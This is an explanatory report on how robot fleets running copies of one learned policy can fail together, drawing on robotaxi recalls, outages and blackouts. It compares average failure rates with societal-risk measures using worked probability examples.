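# Fleet-Wide Correlated Robot Failures and Societal Risk Criteria

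## Shared robot software and the limits of an average failure rate

A common-mode failure occurs when many machines fail in the same way from one shared cause. Robot fleets are vulnerable because a company that has trained software to control one robot usually installs it on all of them. A flaw in that software is then present in thousands of robots, and an unfamiliar situation or a bad update may trigger it in many of them at once. Developers tend to state the safety of their machines as an average, such as crashes per mile or deaths per hour of operation. That average is the same whether ten people die in ten separate accidents or in one. Regulators of chemical plants and other major hazards have long set separate limits on accidents that kill many people. It is an open question whether robot fleets also need such a limit, and in what form.

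### The learned policy and its copies

The shared software is a learned policy, a trained model that turns a robot's sensor readings into actions. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a paper on training up to 96 robots together, describes a typical one. The policy, written π_θ(A_t | o_t, g), takes in images from several cameras and readings of the robot's own joints at time t (together o_t), along with an instruction in words (g), and returns a short sequence of movements (A_t). The θ stands for the parameters, a large set of numbers that training adjusts until the robot does the task well. These parameters determine how the robot responds to a person's hand. No engineer writes a rule such as "stop if a hand is near the gripper", and nobody can tell what the robot will do by inspecting the parameters.

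Two robots with the same θ do not move in unison, since each has its own surroundings, but they tend to handle the same kind of scene equally well or equally badly. It is hard to predict which scenes they will handle badly. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the performance of leading general-purpose AI systems as "jagged" because they excel at some difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones, including counting objects in an image and reasoning about physical space. The report's subject is not robot fleets, but robot policies of the kind just described build on models of vision and language, so their performance is probably uneven too. Every copy of a policy has the same gaps. When US regulators examined a software defect in Waymo's driverless cars in spring 2026, they estimated that 100% of the 3,791 vehicles had it (Fox Business, *Waymo recalls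 massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*, 2026).

Companies copy one policy to every robot partly because training is expensive and copying costs almost nothing, and partly because a shared policy can learn from the whole fleet's data. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, robots assigned to the same task use a shared policy and send records of their attempts to a common store. Successful attempts supply movements to imitate, and failed attempts determine which of those successes the policy should practise more. The updated policy then goes back to the robots. On a multi-stage phone-packaging task, training with 96 robots raised the success rate from 79.2% to 98.3%. Larger fleets generally did better when the collection time per robot was held fixed. The tests used two robots that had contributed no training data, so the improvement carried over to other machines,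 as a company with thousands of robots would need. Luo Jianlan, chief scientist at the Chinese humanoid maker AgiBot, says in Xinhua's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* (2026) that having more robots in use means more real-world data, and that more data means better models.

Sharing a policy can make robots more reliable on average. A company that split its robots among several unrelated policies would protect itself somewhat against a common flaw, but each policy would presumably learn from less experience.

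Here, a fleet means all the robots running the same version of a policy, whoever owns them and wherever they work. A hospital and a warehouse on different continents can have robots in the same fleet without knowing of each other. The boundary between fleets is not always clear. In the 96-robot experiment, individual robots could run different versions during learning, and a new version that developers make by adjusting an old one may well keep the old one's weaknesses.

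### How large fleets are in 2026

Driverless taxis provide the clearest numbers because the company that develops the software often runs the cars too. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo, the largest American operator, had 4,488 vehicles at the end of November 2026. These vehicles use the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's driving system, so strictly speaking, they form more than one fleet. In a June 2026 letter, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), listed 3,871 units of the fifth-generation system alone. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) cites a report by the news site Semafor, based on unnamed sources, that the company wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later. The November count makes the 2026 target look doubtful.

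The cars are also close together. Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (2026) reproduces a Bloomberg breakdown that puts more than 1,200 of them in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix. In California they completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, or about 51,000 a day, according to state data in Hubbard's *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). In China, Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September and planned for 3,500 by the end of the year, as wallstreet-online's *75 % mehr Umsatz* reported.

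Humanoid robots are harder to count. For the first half of 2026, the research firm Smart Analytics Global estimated roughly 19,100 shipments worldwide (WAM, *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says*, 2026). Counterpoint Research estimated over 22,000 (The Standard, *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot*, 2026), and the market researcher IDC nearly 25,000 (Gasgoo, *IDC*, 2026). The head of a Chinese industry body claimed more than 40,000 from China alone (Liao, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, 2026). Definitions may explain part of the gap, because Unitree, AgiBot's main rival, objects to counting robots on wheels as humanoids. All of these half-year figures exceed the roughly 13,000 shipments that the consultancy Omdia estimated for the whole of 2025.

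However, the largest group of humanoids that run one policy near the public is probably far smaller than the headline shipment numbers. Unitree's G1, the most-shipped model, accounts for about 7,000 units, but a laboratory that buys one can load its own software. El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) reports that 33.6% of humanoids are used for entertainment and 27% for data production and research, against 12.8% for manufacturing and 4.9% for logistics. Smart Analytics Global puts industrial and commercial uses above 70%, perhaps because "commercial" can include a good deal of entertainment.

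The same caution applies even more to factory robots. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) counted a record five million industrial robots in operation in 2025, with more than 600,000 installed that year, and almost 250,000 professional service robots shipped. It counts any reprogrammable arm with three or more axes as an industrial robot, whether or not a trained model controls it, and many such arms repeat fixed movements. Learned policies could one day run machinery on the scale of those five million robots, but the fleets documented today have thousands of members.

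### From a rate to deaths per year

A rate target is a limit on average harm, per robot-hour or per year. An obvious place to find one is the record of human injuries. Suppose that 4 of every 100,000 workers die on the job each year, which is roughly the American level, and that each works 2,000 hours. The rate is 4 ÷ (100,000 × 2,000), or 2 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour: one death in every 50 million hours of work. A regulator might then require that robots kill people no more often than that per hour of operation. For an invented fleet of 10,000 robots, each running 5,000 hours a year, the target allows

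10,000 robots × 5,000 hours × 2 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour = 1 expected death per year.

"Expected" has a technical meaning here. An expected value is the average of all possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. One expected death per year means that over a very long run of such years the deaths would average one a year. It does not mean that one person will die each year, or even that a year with one death is typical. (The allowance also grows with the fleet. At 20,000 robots the same rate permits two expected deaths.)

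Companies calculate their public safety claims in the same way. Waymo says that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) cites the company's own data, over 170 million driverless miles, for the claim that it is 13 times safer than people in crashes involving pedestrians. Neither figure is a legal target, but both come from dividing the number of events by exposure and comparing the result with the human rate. Robot researchers do much the same in the laboratory. *Learning from Fleet Experience* measures reliability as the expected share of attempts that succeed, so a policy with 98.3% success fails about 17 times in 1,000. This average is the same whether the 17 failures happen on 17 different days or all within one hour.

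The calculation above holds whether or not the accidents are related, because expected values add up the same way however the events are connected. If each of 10,000 robots has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing one person this year, the expected total is one death, whether the robots fail separately or all together. The expected total therefore cannot show which of these two cases applies.

People make the assumption when they interpret the result. Two events are independent if learning that one has happened does not change the probability of the other. A roofer's fall in Ohio barely changes the chance of a fall in Oregon. When accidents are mostly independent, bad luck in one place offsets good luck in another, so the yearly total stays near its average and the average is a decent summary of the danger. Human injury statistics roughly fit this pattern because workers act on their own separate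 judgment. A robot safety target based on those statistics keeps the number without ensuring the independence that made it informative.

### Equal averages and different worst years

Consider a street of 100 houses beside a river. Each house has a 1% chance of being burgled each year, independently of the others. The river floods once a century on average and ruins every house when it does. The expected number of houses hit per year is one from burglary (100 × 1%) and one from flooding (1% × 100).

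| | Burglary | Flood |
|---|---|---|
| Expected houses hit per year | 1 | 1 |
| One household's yearly chance | 1% | 1% |
| Chance of a year with no house hit | 37% | 99% |
| Chance of a year with five or more houses hit | about 0.3% | 1% |
| Houses hit in the flood year, or in a very bad year for burglary | 5 or 6 | 100 |

Burglary causes steady losses that the neighbours could cover from a common fund. A flood would empty the fund on the first day and leave no dry house in the street to sleep in. Someone who studied 20 years of claims would have about an 82% chance of finding no flood, and would then conclude that flooding was a smaller risk than burglary.

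Something similar may be true of driverless miles. A person who drives 12,000 miles a year would take about 14,000 years to drive 170 million miles, so that total provides a great deal of evidence about accidents that affect one car at a time. But the cars drove those miles at the same time, within a few years and on a limited number of software versions. For a fault introduced by an update, or a situation that affects all of a city's cars on one evening, the much smaller number of updates and evenings matters more than the number of miles.

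Safety engineers distinguish individual risk from societal risk. Individual risk is the yearly chance that an activity kills a particular person. Societal risk is the relation between the number of deaths in an accident and how often accidents of that size happen. In the street example, which counts houses instead of lives, burglary and flooding pose the same individual risk, 1% a year, but very different societal risks.

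Suppose that 100,000 people spend their days near the invented fleet's 10,000 robots and are equally exposed. One expected death a year gives each of them an individual risk of 1 in 100,000 a year. That risk is the same whether the robots kill one person in a typical year or kill nobody for decades and then 50 people in an afternoon, provided the long-run average is the same. The pattern makes no difference to a worker who cares only about her own chances, but it matters to emergency services, hospitals, insurers and a government that must decide whether to let the robots back on the street.

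A limit on individual risk fixes one weakness of an average failure rate. If most of the danger fell on a few maintenance technicians, the fleet could meet its rate target while exposing them to a risk that few people would accept. An individual limit would rule that out. But it would not prevent many failures from happening at once when the risk is spread evenly over people, and robots running copies of one policy could fail together in this way.

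On one view, every death is equally bad, so 50 deaths in one accident are as bad as 50 accidents with one death each, and a regulator need only hold down the expected number of deaths. A separate limit on large accidents could even do harm if meeting it meant giving up a shared policy that saves lives on average. Others think that large accidents do damage that a count of deaths leaves out, or that an expected value is too fragile to rely on when most of it comes from events that have not happened yet. In the established hazardous industries, regulators who wanted a further limit have often drawn it on a frequency-number (F-N) curve, which plots how often accidents kill N or more people. To set such a limit, a regulator must decide which deaths belong to one accident and whose accidents to add together. A chemical plant's site boundary helps with both decisions, but the robots in a fleet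 may belong to hundreds of owners in dozens of countries and share only a file of parameters. It therefore remains an open question what a safety target for such a fleet should limit besides the average.

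## How one flaw reaches every copy

Robots in a fleet can fail together because they run copies of the same policy, but also because they receive the same updates, depend on the same remote staff and servers, and often work in the same city under the same weather. An attacker who gets into one of these shared systems may reach many robots through it. Most of the evidence comes from robotaxis, because they work on public roads, where police, passengers and regulators notice failures.

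### Blind spots in the policy

A blind spot is a kind of scene that a policy handles badly. Every copy has it from the day of installation, but it does no harm until a robot meets such a scene. In Phoenix on 11 December 2023, a truck was towing a pickup that faced backwards and sat at an angle across a turn lane and a traffic lane. A Waymo car hit the pickup. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes both collisions to the same error. The software misjudged where the pickup would go because the pickup and the tow truck pointed in different directions. Neither Waymo car had passengers, and the collisions caused minor damage and no injuries.

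The two errors were correlated because both cars ran the same software. The first collision was therefore strong evidence that the next Waymo car to come up behind that truck would hit it too. Fronteras Desk's *Waymo issues recall after 2 vehicles collide with same tow truck* (2024) reports that the recall covered about 444 cars. Many of them would presumably have made the same mistake, but few cars ever drive behind a pickup being towed backwards.

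Road works are much more common. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted, lists 13 entries into closed freeway work zones. One car drove past ramp-closure signs into a planned work zone in Phoenix on 11 April 2026, and five more did so on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operation tracked closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. According to Waymo, the software had failed to recognise the work zone, given too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. The filing mentions no collisions or injuries.

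All 3,871 cars in that recall had the defect, but the 13 listed entries involved at most about one car in 300. (Waymo also refers to "other events", so 13 is a minimum.) Twelve of the 13 entries happened on two days, perhaps because several cars came upon the same closure. The number of failures from a blind spot therefore depends on how many robots meet the difficult scene and when. A rare failure can become common overnight without any change in the software, for example when a highway agency puts out cones on a busy freeway.

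A policy can also have blind spots in what it keeps track of over time. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes a crash on 8 May 2026 at an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. A Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to, but cross-traffic then hid the officer from view. The intersection looked clear, so the car rolled forward and collided with another vehicle.

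Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* reports that Amazon's Zoox recalled more than a hundred robotaxis in July 2026 because they failed to identify smoke. One of them had driven into an active emergency. A flaw in Zoox's software may not exist in Waymo's, which is one reason to define a fleet by its software version.

### Faulty updates

An update can introduce a new flaw or bring back an old one. The flaw spreads when the company chooses to release the update, and how fast it spreads depends on how the company delivers changes. Waymo's recall repairs give some idea of that speed, because a faulty update would go out through the same channels.

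| Change | Cars in the recall | Time from first car to last |
|---|---|---|
| Software for towed vehicles | about 444 | 23 days (20 December 2023 to 12 January 2024) |
| Software for freeway work zones | 3,871 | 13 days (16 to 29 June 2026) |
| Software for police hand signals | 4,488 | about 7 weeks (mid-September to 6 November 2026) |
| Maps and operating limits for flooded roads | 3,791 | same day (20 April 2026) |

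The software took weeks to reach every car, but the flood measures took less than a day because Waymo did not have to change the driving software. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the company changed the cars' maps and used weather-related controls to keep them away from roads that might flood. This speed is useful in an emergency, but it also means that a mistake in a map or an operating rule could reach thousands of cars before anyone had seen its effect on the first few.

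The clearest example of a bad update is the faulty file that CrowdStrike, a security company, sent in July 2024 to Windows machines running its software. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had crashed. A robot fleet that receives updates as fast could fail just as quickly, and some of the robots might be moving at the time.

An update that stops every robot from starting is easy to notice, but it is harder to notice one that improves the policy's average performance while making it slightly worse at handling a rare event, such as a child running out from behind a van. The company could install that update on every robot and see its statistics improve for months before enough robots encountered the rare event to reveal the problem.

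### Failed remote services

Many robots depend on a mobile network, a server, or staff who help when the software can't decide what to do. If one of these fails, the robots that rely on it can fail together, even if their policies are good.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car first requests confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to go, and waits until someone answers. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission, some traffic lights were out by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose well above their usual volume. The staff fell behind, and some cars stood still at dark intersections. The company suspended its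 service at about 5:55 pm.

A system can cope for hours and then fail quickly once requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. Suppose remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute. At 30 requests a minute, hardly anyone waits. At 60, the backlog grows by 20 every minute, so after ten minutes 200 cars are waiting and the last of them will wait another five minutes. (These numbers are invented. Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote staff it has per car.) The waiting cars also slow the traffic around them. During the blackout, they blocked each other in some places, according to a commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the operator treats each car as a separate problem.

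Waymo logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. This total includes ordinary traffic delays, so not every stop was due to a dark traffic light. Only 829 Waymo cars operated in the area during those hours, so many must have stopped more than once. Some accounts mistake the number of stops for the number of cars, as when SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, wrote of "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" in its summary of a hearing in March 2026. Over 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. In the rest, at least 63 according to SFCTA, staff or emergency workers had to retrieve the car manually.

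A crash rate would not measure how the cars disrupted emergency services. They did not cause a wave of crashes, but at least three of them directly hindered emergency crews. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation, adds that emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and spent almost three hours on the line, on a day when 911 calls rose by 40%.

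Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked during smaller outages. A safeguard that suited a few cars became a common-mode failure when hundreds needed it at once. Testing one car at one dark intersection would not have revealed the problem.

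Baidu's robotaxi service in Wuhan, Apollo Go, had a more sudden stoppage. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 pm on 31 March 2026 that its cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer cited by Reuters put the number of cars at 100 or more. Witnesses told TechNode that some had stopped in fast lanes or in the middle of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing.

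Police reported no injuries, but Wang (2026) writes that passengers waited for hours and that online videos showed other vehicles rear-ending stopped cars. The cause remained unclear in the days that followed. Police blamed a "system failure", Apollo Go's customer service mentioned network abnormalities, and EVMagz noted that Baidu had not issued an official explanation. If the network was at fault, every car that needed it would have lost it at the same moment, regardless of location or passengers.

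### Changes across a city or a season

Many robots can fail at once because their surroundings change, even when the robots and their services stay the same. The San Francisco stoppage had two shared causes. A blackout hit much of the city, and the cars then overloaded the same remote staff. Public holidays can have a similar effect. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic near San Francisco's Presidio. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reports that some idled until their batteries ran out and blocked traffic for hours. One car caught fire after driving over fireworks, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*, which reports no injuries.

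The change in conditions may take minutes, as with a power cut, or weeks, as with the arrival of winter. Slow changes are easy to underestimate because a fleet can build up an excellent record in the months before them, but a million miles driven on dry streets provide little evidence about how the fleet will handle flooded ones.

Waymo encountered that problem on 20 April 2026, when an empty car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The software detected the water and slowed the car, but did not stop it. Waymo recalled all 3,791 cars because of that one event. This would be an odd response to one human driver's mistake, but it made sense here because the other cars would probably have made the same mistake.

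A Waymo car later drove into a flooded street in Atlanta, and the company had to pause its service there. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes the opposite problem, when cars blocked intersections in heavy rain, apparently because they would not drive through the water. Waymo paused its San Francisco service at about 11 am on 18 November. The two episodes illustrate a trade-off, because a company that makes every copy more cautious about water may also make every copy more likely to stop in the road. Nobody has shown that the earlier flood measures made the cars too cautious.

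### Security breaches

A security breach differs from the other causes because someone intends it. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robots and other physical AI systems, groups the services that connect a fleet to its developer: update channels, remote diagnostics, training servers and shared models. An intruder who controlled one of these could in principle affect every robot that accepts what it sends, as fast as an ordinary update or command would travel.

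Other attacks work on one robot at a time. For example, an attacker might feed false signals to a robot's sensors, which usually requires being near it. The same attack would tend to work on other copies, but the attacker would have to repeat it for each one. Feng and colleagues point out that an attacker's laser pulse and a chance reflection can produce the same error in perception. The physical danger may be identical, even though engineers have traditionally treated accidents and attacks as separate subjects.

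Attacks are very different from floods and power cuts when it comes to estimating frequency, because an attacker can choose a moment when most robots are near people. An attacker may also wait until the whole fleet has a flaw before using it. A long record without breaches is therefore weaker evidence of future safety than a long record without brake failures.

### Bursts, clusters and series

Shared causes produce failures on three timescales. One is a burst, in which many robots fail within minutes or an hour. A burst requires a cause that reaches many robots at once, such as a lost network connection or a power cut, and it is usually over before anyone can repair the software. Wuhan is the clearest case. The San Francisco stoppage built up more slowly, but service was still suspended less than an hour after requests surged.

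A cluster is a run of failures that lasts until the company finds a fix or takes the robots out of the situation that causes them. The two collisions with the towed pickup form a very small cluster. Waymo began installing new software nine days later and reported no further collisions of that kind. The work-zone entries took longer to deal with. It took 79 days from the first listed entry until every car had the new software.

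Even then, the trouble on freeways returned. AutoSpies counts eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November 2026 and three more on 9 November. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped driving on freeways nationwide. It reported no related collisions or injuries to regulators, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The autumn incidents may have a somewhat different cause in the software, but either way, sending a fix to every car does not guarantee that it works.

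In a series, one defect causes separate accidents or violations over months, often in several cities. For example, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo cars that had stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm sometimes set off again too early. Investigators documented cars passing stopped buses in Atlanta and Austin. Waymo finished installing a remedy in November 2025. According to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, the regulator opened an inquiry a year later into whether the remedy had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after the installation.

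A series is easy to mistake for ordinary bad luck. A police officer who sees a car pass a bus has no reason to suspect that a car in another state is about to do the same. Someone has to collect the reports and notice that they describe the same defect. An average failure rate measures a series fairly well, since there is a steady flow of failures to count. It is much less informative about a burst, because a fleet might run for years without one.

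In the bursts described here, the cars stopped. Cars that moved into danger, by entering floodwater or work zones or by passing school buses, did so singly or a few at a time. This helps explain why the record contains a good deal of correlated failure but no accident with many deaths. Software that stops a car when its confidence is low will often turn a dangerous error into an inconvenient one. Stopping offers less protection on an elevated expressway, where the next driver may be going at full speed, or in front of a fire engine. For some future robots, such as one lifting a patient out of bed, stopping might cause the injury.

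A burst of dangerous movements would require a flaw in many copies, a trigger that reaches them together, and people close enough to be hurt. Blind spots can be the flaw, and in Wuhan and San Francisco a trigger reached a hundred or more robots in an evening. No case here combines all three conditions. That is somewhat reassuring, but large fleets have existed for only a few years, which is too short a time to conclude that the combination is impossible.

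### How far human errors are independent

Human errors are also partly correlated. Rain makes many drivers skid on the same morning, and holidays fill the roads with tired and drunk drivers. When the clocks go forward in spring, nearly every driver in a country may lose an hour of sleep on the same night. Fritz and colleagues estimated in 2020 that fatal crashes in the United States rise by about 6% in the following week. Human drivers also had trouble during the San Francisco blackout. Waymo blamed the city-wide gridlock mainly on the outage and the number of dark signals, and police had to direct traffic.

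People can also learn the same mistake. In 2001, American Airlines Flight 587 crashed in New York after the first officer pushed the rudder pedals back and forth so hard that the tail fin broke off. The crash killed 265 people. US investigators concluded that the airline's training programme, which other pilots there had also taken, had contributed to his response. This is quite close to a blind spot in a learned policy, because the flaw was present in many pilots and became deadly when one of them met a situation that triggered it.

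Human failures are correlated too, so the difference between humans and robots is largely one of degree. Suppose an icy morning makes each driver ten times as likely to crash, raising the chance from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. Among 50,000 drivers, the expected number of crashes rises from 0.5 to 5. The ice affects everyone, but about 49,995 people should still arrive safely, because they drive at different speeds, notice different things and have different amounts of experience. If a fleet of cars instead runs copies of one policy that misclassifies the ice on a certain bend as a wet road, most of the cars that reach the bend might slide off it.

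The same similarity can make robots safer. If the policy handles ice well, nearly every copy will get round the bend, even on mornings when many people would not. A fleet can therefore have a much better average safety record than human drivers and still be prone to bursts of failures. Engadget cites a report by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, that Waymo's cars had roughly 65% fewer crashes than human drivers in 2025, the same year as the blackout.

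People also tend to adapt sooner than robots. A driver who sees the car ahead skid will usually slow down, and a local radio story may warn thousands of others. A robot can respond to what its sensors detect, but its parameters normally stay the same until the next update, so a second copy may repeat the first one's mistake within minutes. Distance does not help much either, because a policy that struggles with school buses in Atlanta can also struggle with them in Austin, while ice in Denver does not make drivers in Miami skid. Robots may also have to wait for an answer from the same remote office before they cross a dark intersection, which most human drivers do not have to do.

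Once someone finds a flaw, an operator can correct a robot fleet faster than any government could retrain as many human drivers. Waymo put new work-zone software into 3,871 cars in 13 days. But a fleet can also acquire a new flaw that quickly, whereas human drivers rarely all pick up the same bad habit at once.

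## Equal averages, unequal worst cases

Two invented fleets, Fleet A and Fleet B, make it possible to put numbers on the difference between steady losses and rare large ones. Each has 10,000 robots that work 4,000 hours a year and cause 10⁻⁸ deaths per robot-hour on average. The expected toll is the same for both:

10,000 robots × 4,000 hours × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour = 0.4 deaths per year,

or one death every two and a half years.

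In Fleet A, every accident kills one person, and the accidents are independent. In Fleet B, single deaths are slightly rarer, at 0.36 a year, but a common shock kills 40 people once in 1,000 years on average. A common shock is a single random event that can harm people through many robots at once, such as a faulty update that reaches all 10,000 robots on the same afternoon. The shock adds 40 ÷ 1,000 = 0.04 expected deaths a year, which brings Fleet B's total to 0.4, the same as Fleet A's, so both fleets meet the same rate targets.

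The figures of 40 deaths and 1,000 years are made up. No robot fleet has had such an accident, and nobody has the data to estimate how often one would happen.

### Ordinary years and very bad ones

Deaths in Fleet A follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for events that happen independently at a steady average rate. If the average is m a year, the chance of exactly k deaths in a year is e^(−m) × m^k ÷ k!. Single deaths in Fleet B also follow a Poisson distribution, with m = 0.36, but Fleet B also has a chance of about 1 in 1,000 of the shock.

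| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths per year | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Chance of a year with no deaths | 67.0% | 69.7% |
| Chance of exactly one death | 26.8% | 25.1% |
| Chance of two or more deaths | 6.2% | 5.2% |
| Variance of yearly deaths | 0.4 | 1.96 |
| Chance of ten or more deaths | about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | about 10⁻³ |

Almost all years have no shock, and in those years Fleet B averages 10% fewer deaths. As with the flood in the street of 100 houses, 20 years of records would probably contain no shock (the chance is 98%), so they would tend to make Fleet B look slightly safer.

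The fleets differ enormously in their chance of a year with ten or more deaths. Fleet A would need at least ten separate accidents in that year. The formula gives e^(−0.4) × 0.4¹⁰ ÷ 10! for exactly ten deaths, and adding the smaller chances of more than ten brings the total to about 2 × 10⁻¹¹, or once in 50 billion years. No real fleet is that safe, which is a good reason to distrust the assumption of perfect independence that produced the figure. In Fleet B, a single shock is enough, so such a year comes about once in 1,000 years.

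The variance is the average squared distance between a year's deaths and the expected number. Independent accidents of a fixed size contribute their yearly frequency times the square of the number of deaths in each. Fleet A's variance is therefore 0.4 × 1² = 0.4. In Fleet B, the single deaths contribute 0.36 × 1² = 0.36 and the shock contributes 0.001 × 40² = 1.6, for a total of 1.96. The shock accounts for a tenth of Fleet B's expected deaths but about four-fifths of its variance. Comparing variances still understates the difference between the fleets, because Fleet B's variance is about five times Fleet A's, while its chance of ten or more deaths in a year is 50 million times as large.

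### The beta factor and the common-shock model

Safety engineers encountered shared causes of failure when designing backup systems. *Dependent Failures* (Zio, 2025) gives the example of a component that fails with probability 0.2. If a system has 14 of these components and needs only one to work, the chance of total failure is 0.2¹⁴, or about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. But suppose that all 14 draw on one power supply, which fails with probability 10⁻⁵. The system then fails about 60,000 times as often as first calculated, and adding a fifteenth component would not help. Robots in a fleet don't usually back each other up, but Fleet A's tiny chance of ten deaths comes from the same multiplication of small probabilities, which is wrong if the failures share a cause.

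The simplest correction uses the beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures that come from causes shared with its copies. Suppose a pump fails on 1% of the occasions when someone needs it, and its beta factor is 0.1. The pump and an identical backup will both fail from a shared cause about once in 1,000 occasions. They will both fail by coincidence only about once in 12,000. According to the textbook *Risk Assessment*, the international standard IEC 61508 suggests this kind of calculation for electronic safety systems.

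Measured by deaths, Fleet B has a beta factor of 0.04 ÷ 0.4 = 0.1. Counting accidents instead would put the shared fraction below 0.3%, because over 1,000 years the fleet has about 360 accidents that kill one person each and one that kills 40.

The basic beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause disables every copy. For robots, that would usually be too pessimistic, because most will have nobody within reach when the shock comes. *Estimators for the Binomial Failure Rate Common Cause Model* gives statistical methods for a more flexible model proposed by the engineer W. E. Vesely. In that model, shocks arrive at random, and every component has the same probability of failing in each shock, independently of the others. If each of Fleet B's robots had a 0.4% chance of killing one person during a shock, the death toll would average 40 and would usually fall between 28 and 52. The example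 fixes the toll at 40 only to keep the arithmetic simple.

The failures of any two of Fleet B's robots are only very weakly related. Suppose that in a shock, 40 robots chosen at random each kill one person. A particular robot then has a 4 in 100,000 chance of killing someone in a given year. If it does, the chance that another particular robot also kills someone that year rises to about 43 in 100,000. Rausand, in *Risk Assessment*, calls this positive dependence, meaning that the failure of one item makes the failure of another more likely. The correlation between the two robots is only 0.0004, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they always fail together. No test of two robots side by side would detect it. But 10,000 robots form almost 50 million pairs, and each pair adds a little to the variance of the total. If the robots failed independently, the variance would be 0.4.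 The pairs together add 1.56, which gives 1.96 again.

A beta factor also does not determine how large the shared failures are. The following fleets each have 0.4 expected deaths a year and a beta factor of 0.1.

| Deaths in each shock | Average time between shocks | Variance | Chance of ten or more deaths in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 years | 0.52 | about 3 in a million |
| 40 (Fleet B) | 1,000 years | 1.96 | about 1 in 1,000 |
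| 400 | 10,000 years | 16.36 | about 1 in 10,000 |

The fleet with the largest variance does not have the largest chance of ten or more deaths, so comparing these fleets requires knowing how often accidents of each size happen. A frequency-number curve plots this.

### Why growth does not average out a shock

Independent failures even out more in a larger fleet, but a common shock does not. The table below shows the standard deviation of yearly deaths as both fleets grow, assuming that the number of people a shock kills grows in proportion to the number of robots. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and indicates how far a year's death toll typically is from the average.

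| Robots | Expected deaths per year | Standard deviation in Fleet A, relative to expected deaths | Standard deviation in Fleet B, relative to expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 158% | 350% |
| 100,000 | 4 | 50% | 320% |
| 1,000,000 | 40 | 16% | 317% |

With a million robots, Fleet A would kill between 28 and 52 people in about 95% of years. Fleet B would kill about 36 people in an ordinary year and about 4,000 more than that in a year with a shock.

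Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, prove a general theorem to this effect. Both work at the US Federal Reserve, and their concern is the danger to the financial system from software agents that share one AI model, not injuries from robots. The harm that agent k causes in their model is

L_k = a_k × J + ξ_k.

Here J is the common shock, which has size M with probability p and is otherwise zero. The number a_k is the agent's exposure to the shock, and ξ_k is the harm from the agent's own independent failures, with average μ. To measure bad outcomes, Nagaraj and Lee use expected shortfall, the average over the worst cases, for instance the worst 1% of years. They write the share of cases that count as worst as 1 − τ. If the exposures average 1 and the shock is no more likely than that share, the expected shortfall of harm per agent approaches

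M × p ÷ (1 − τ) + μ

as the number of agents grows. The expected harm per agent is only M × p + μ. Without a shock, both expressions shrink to μ, so the worst years end up barely worse than the average year.

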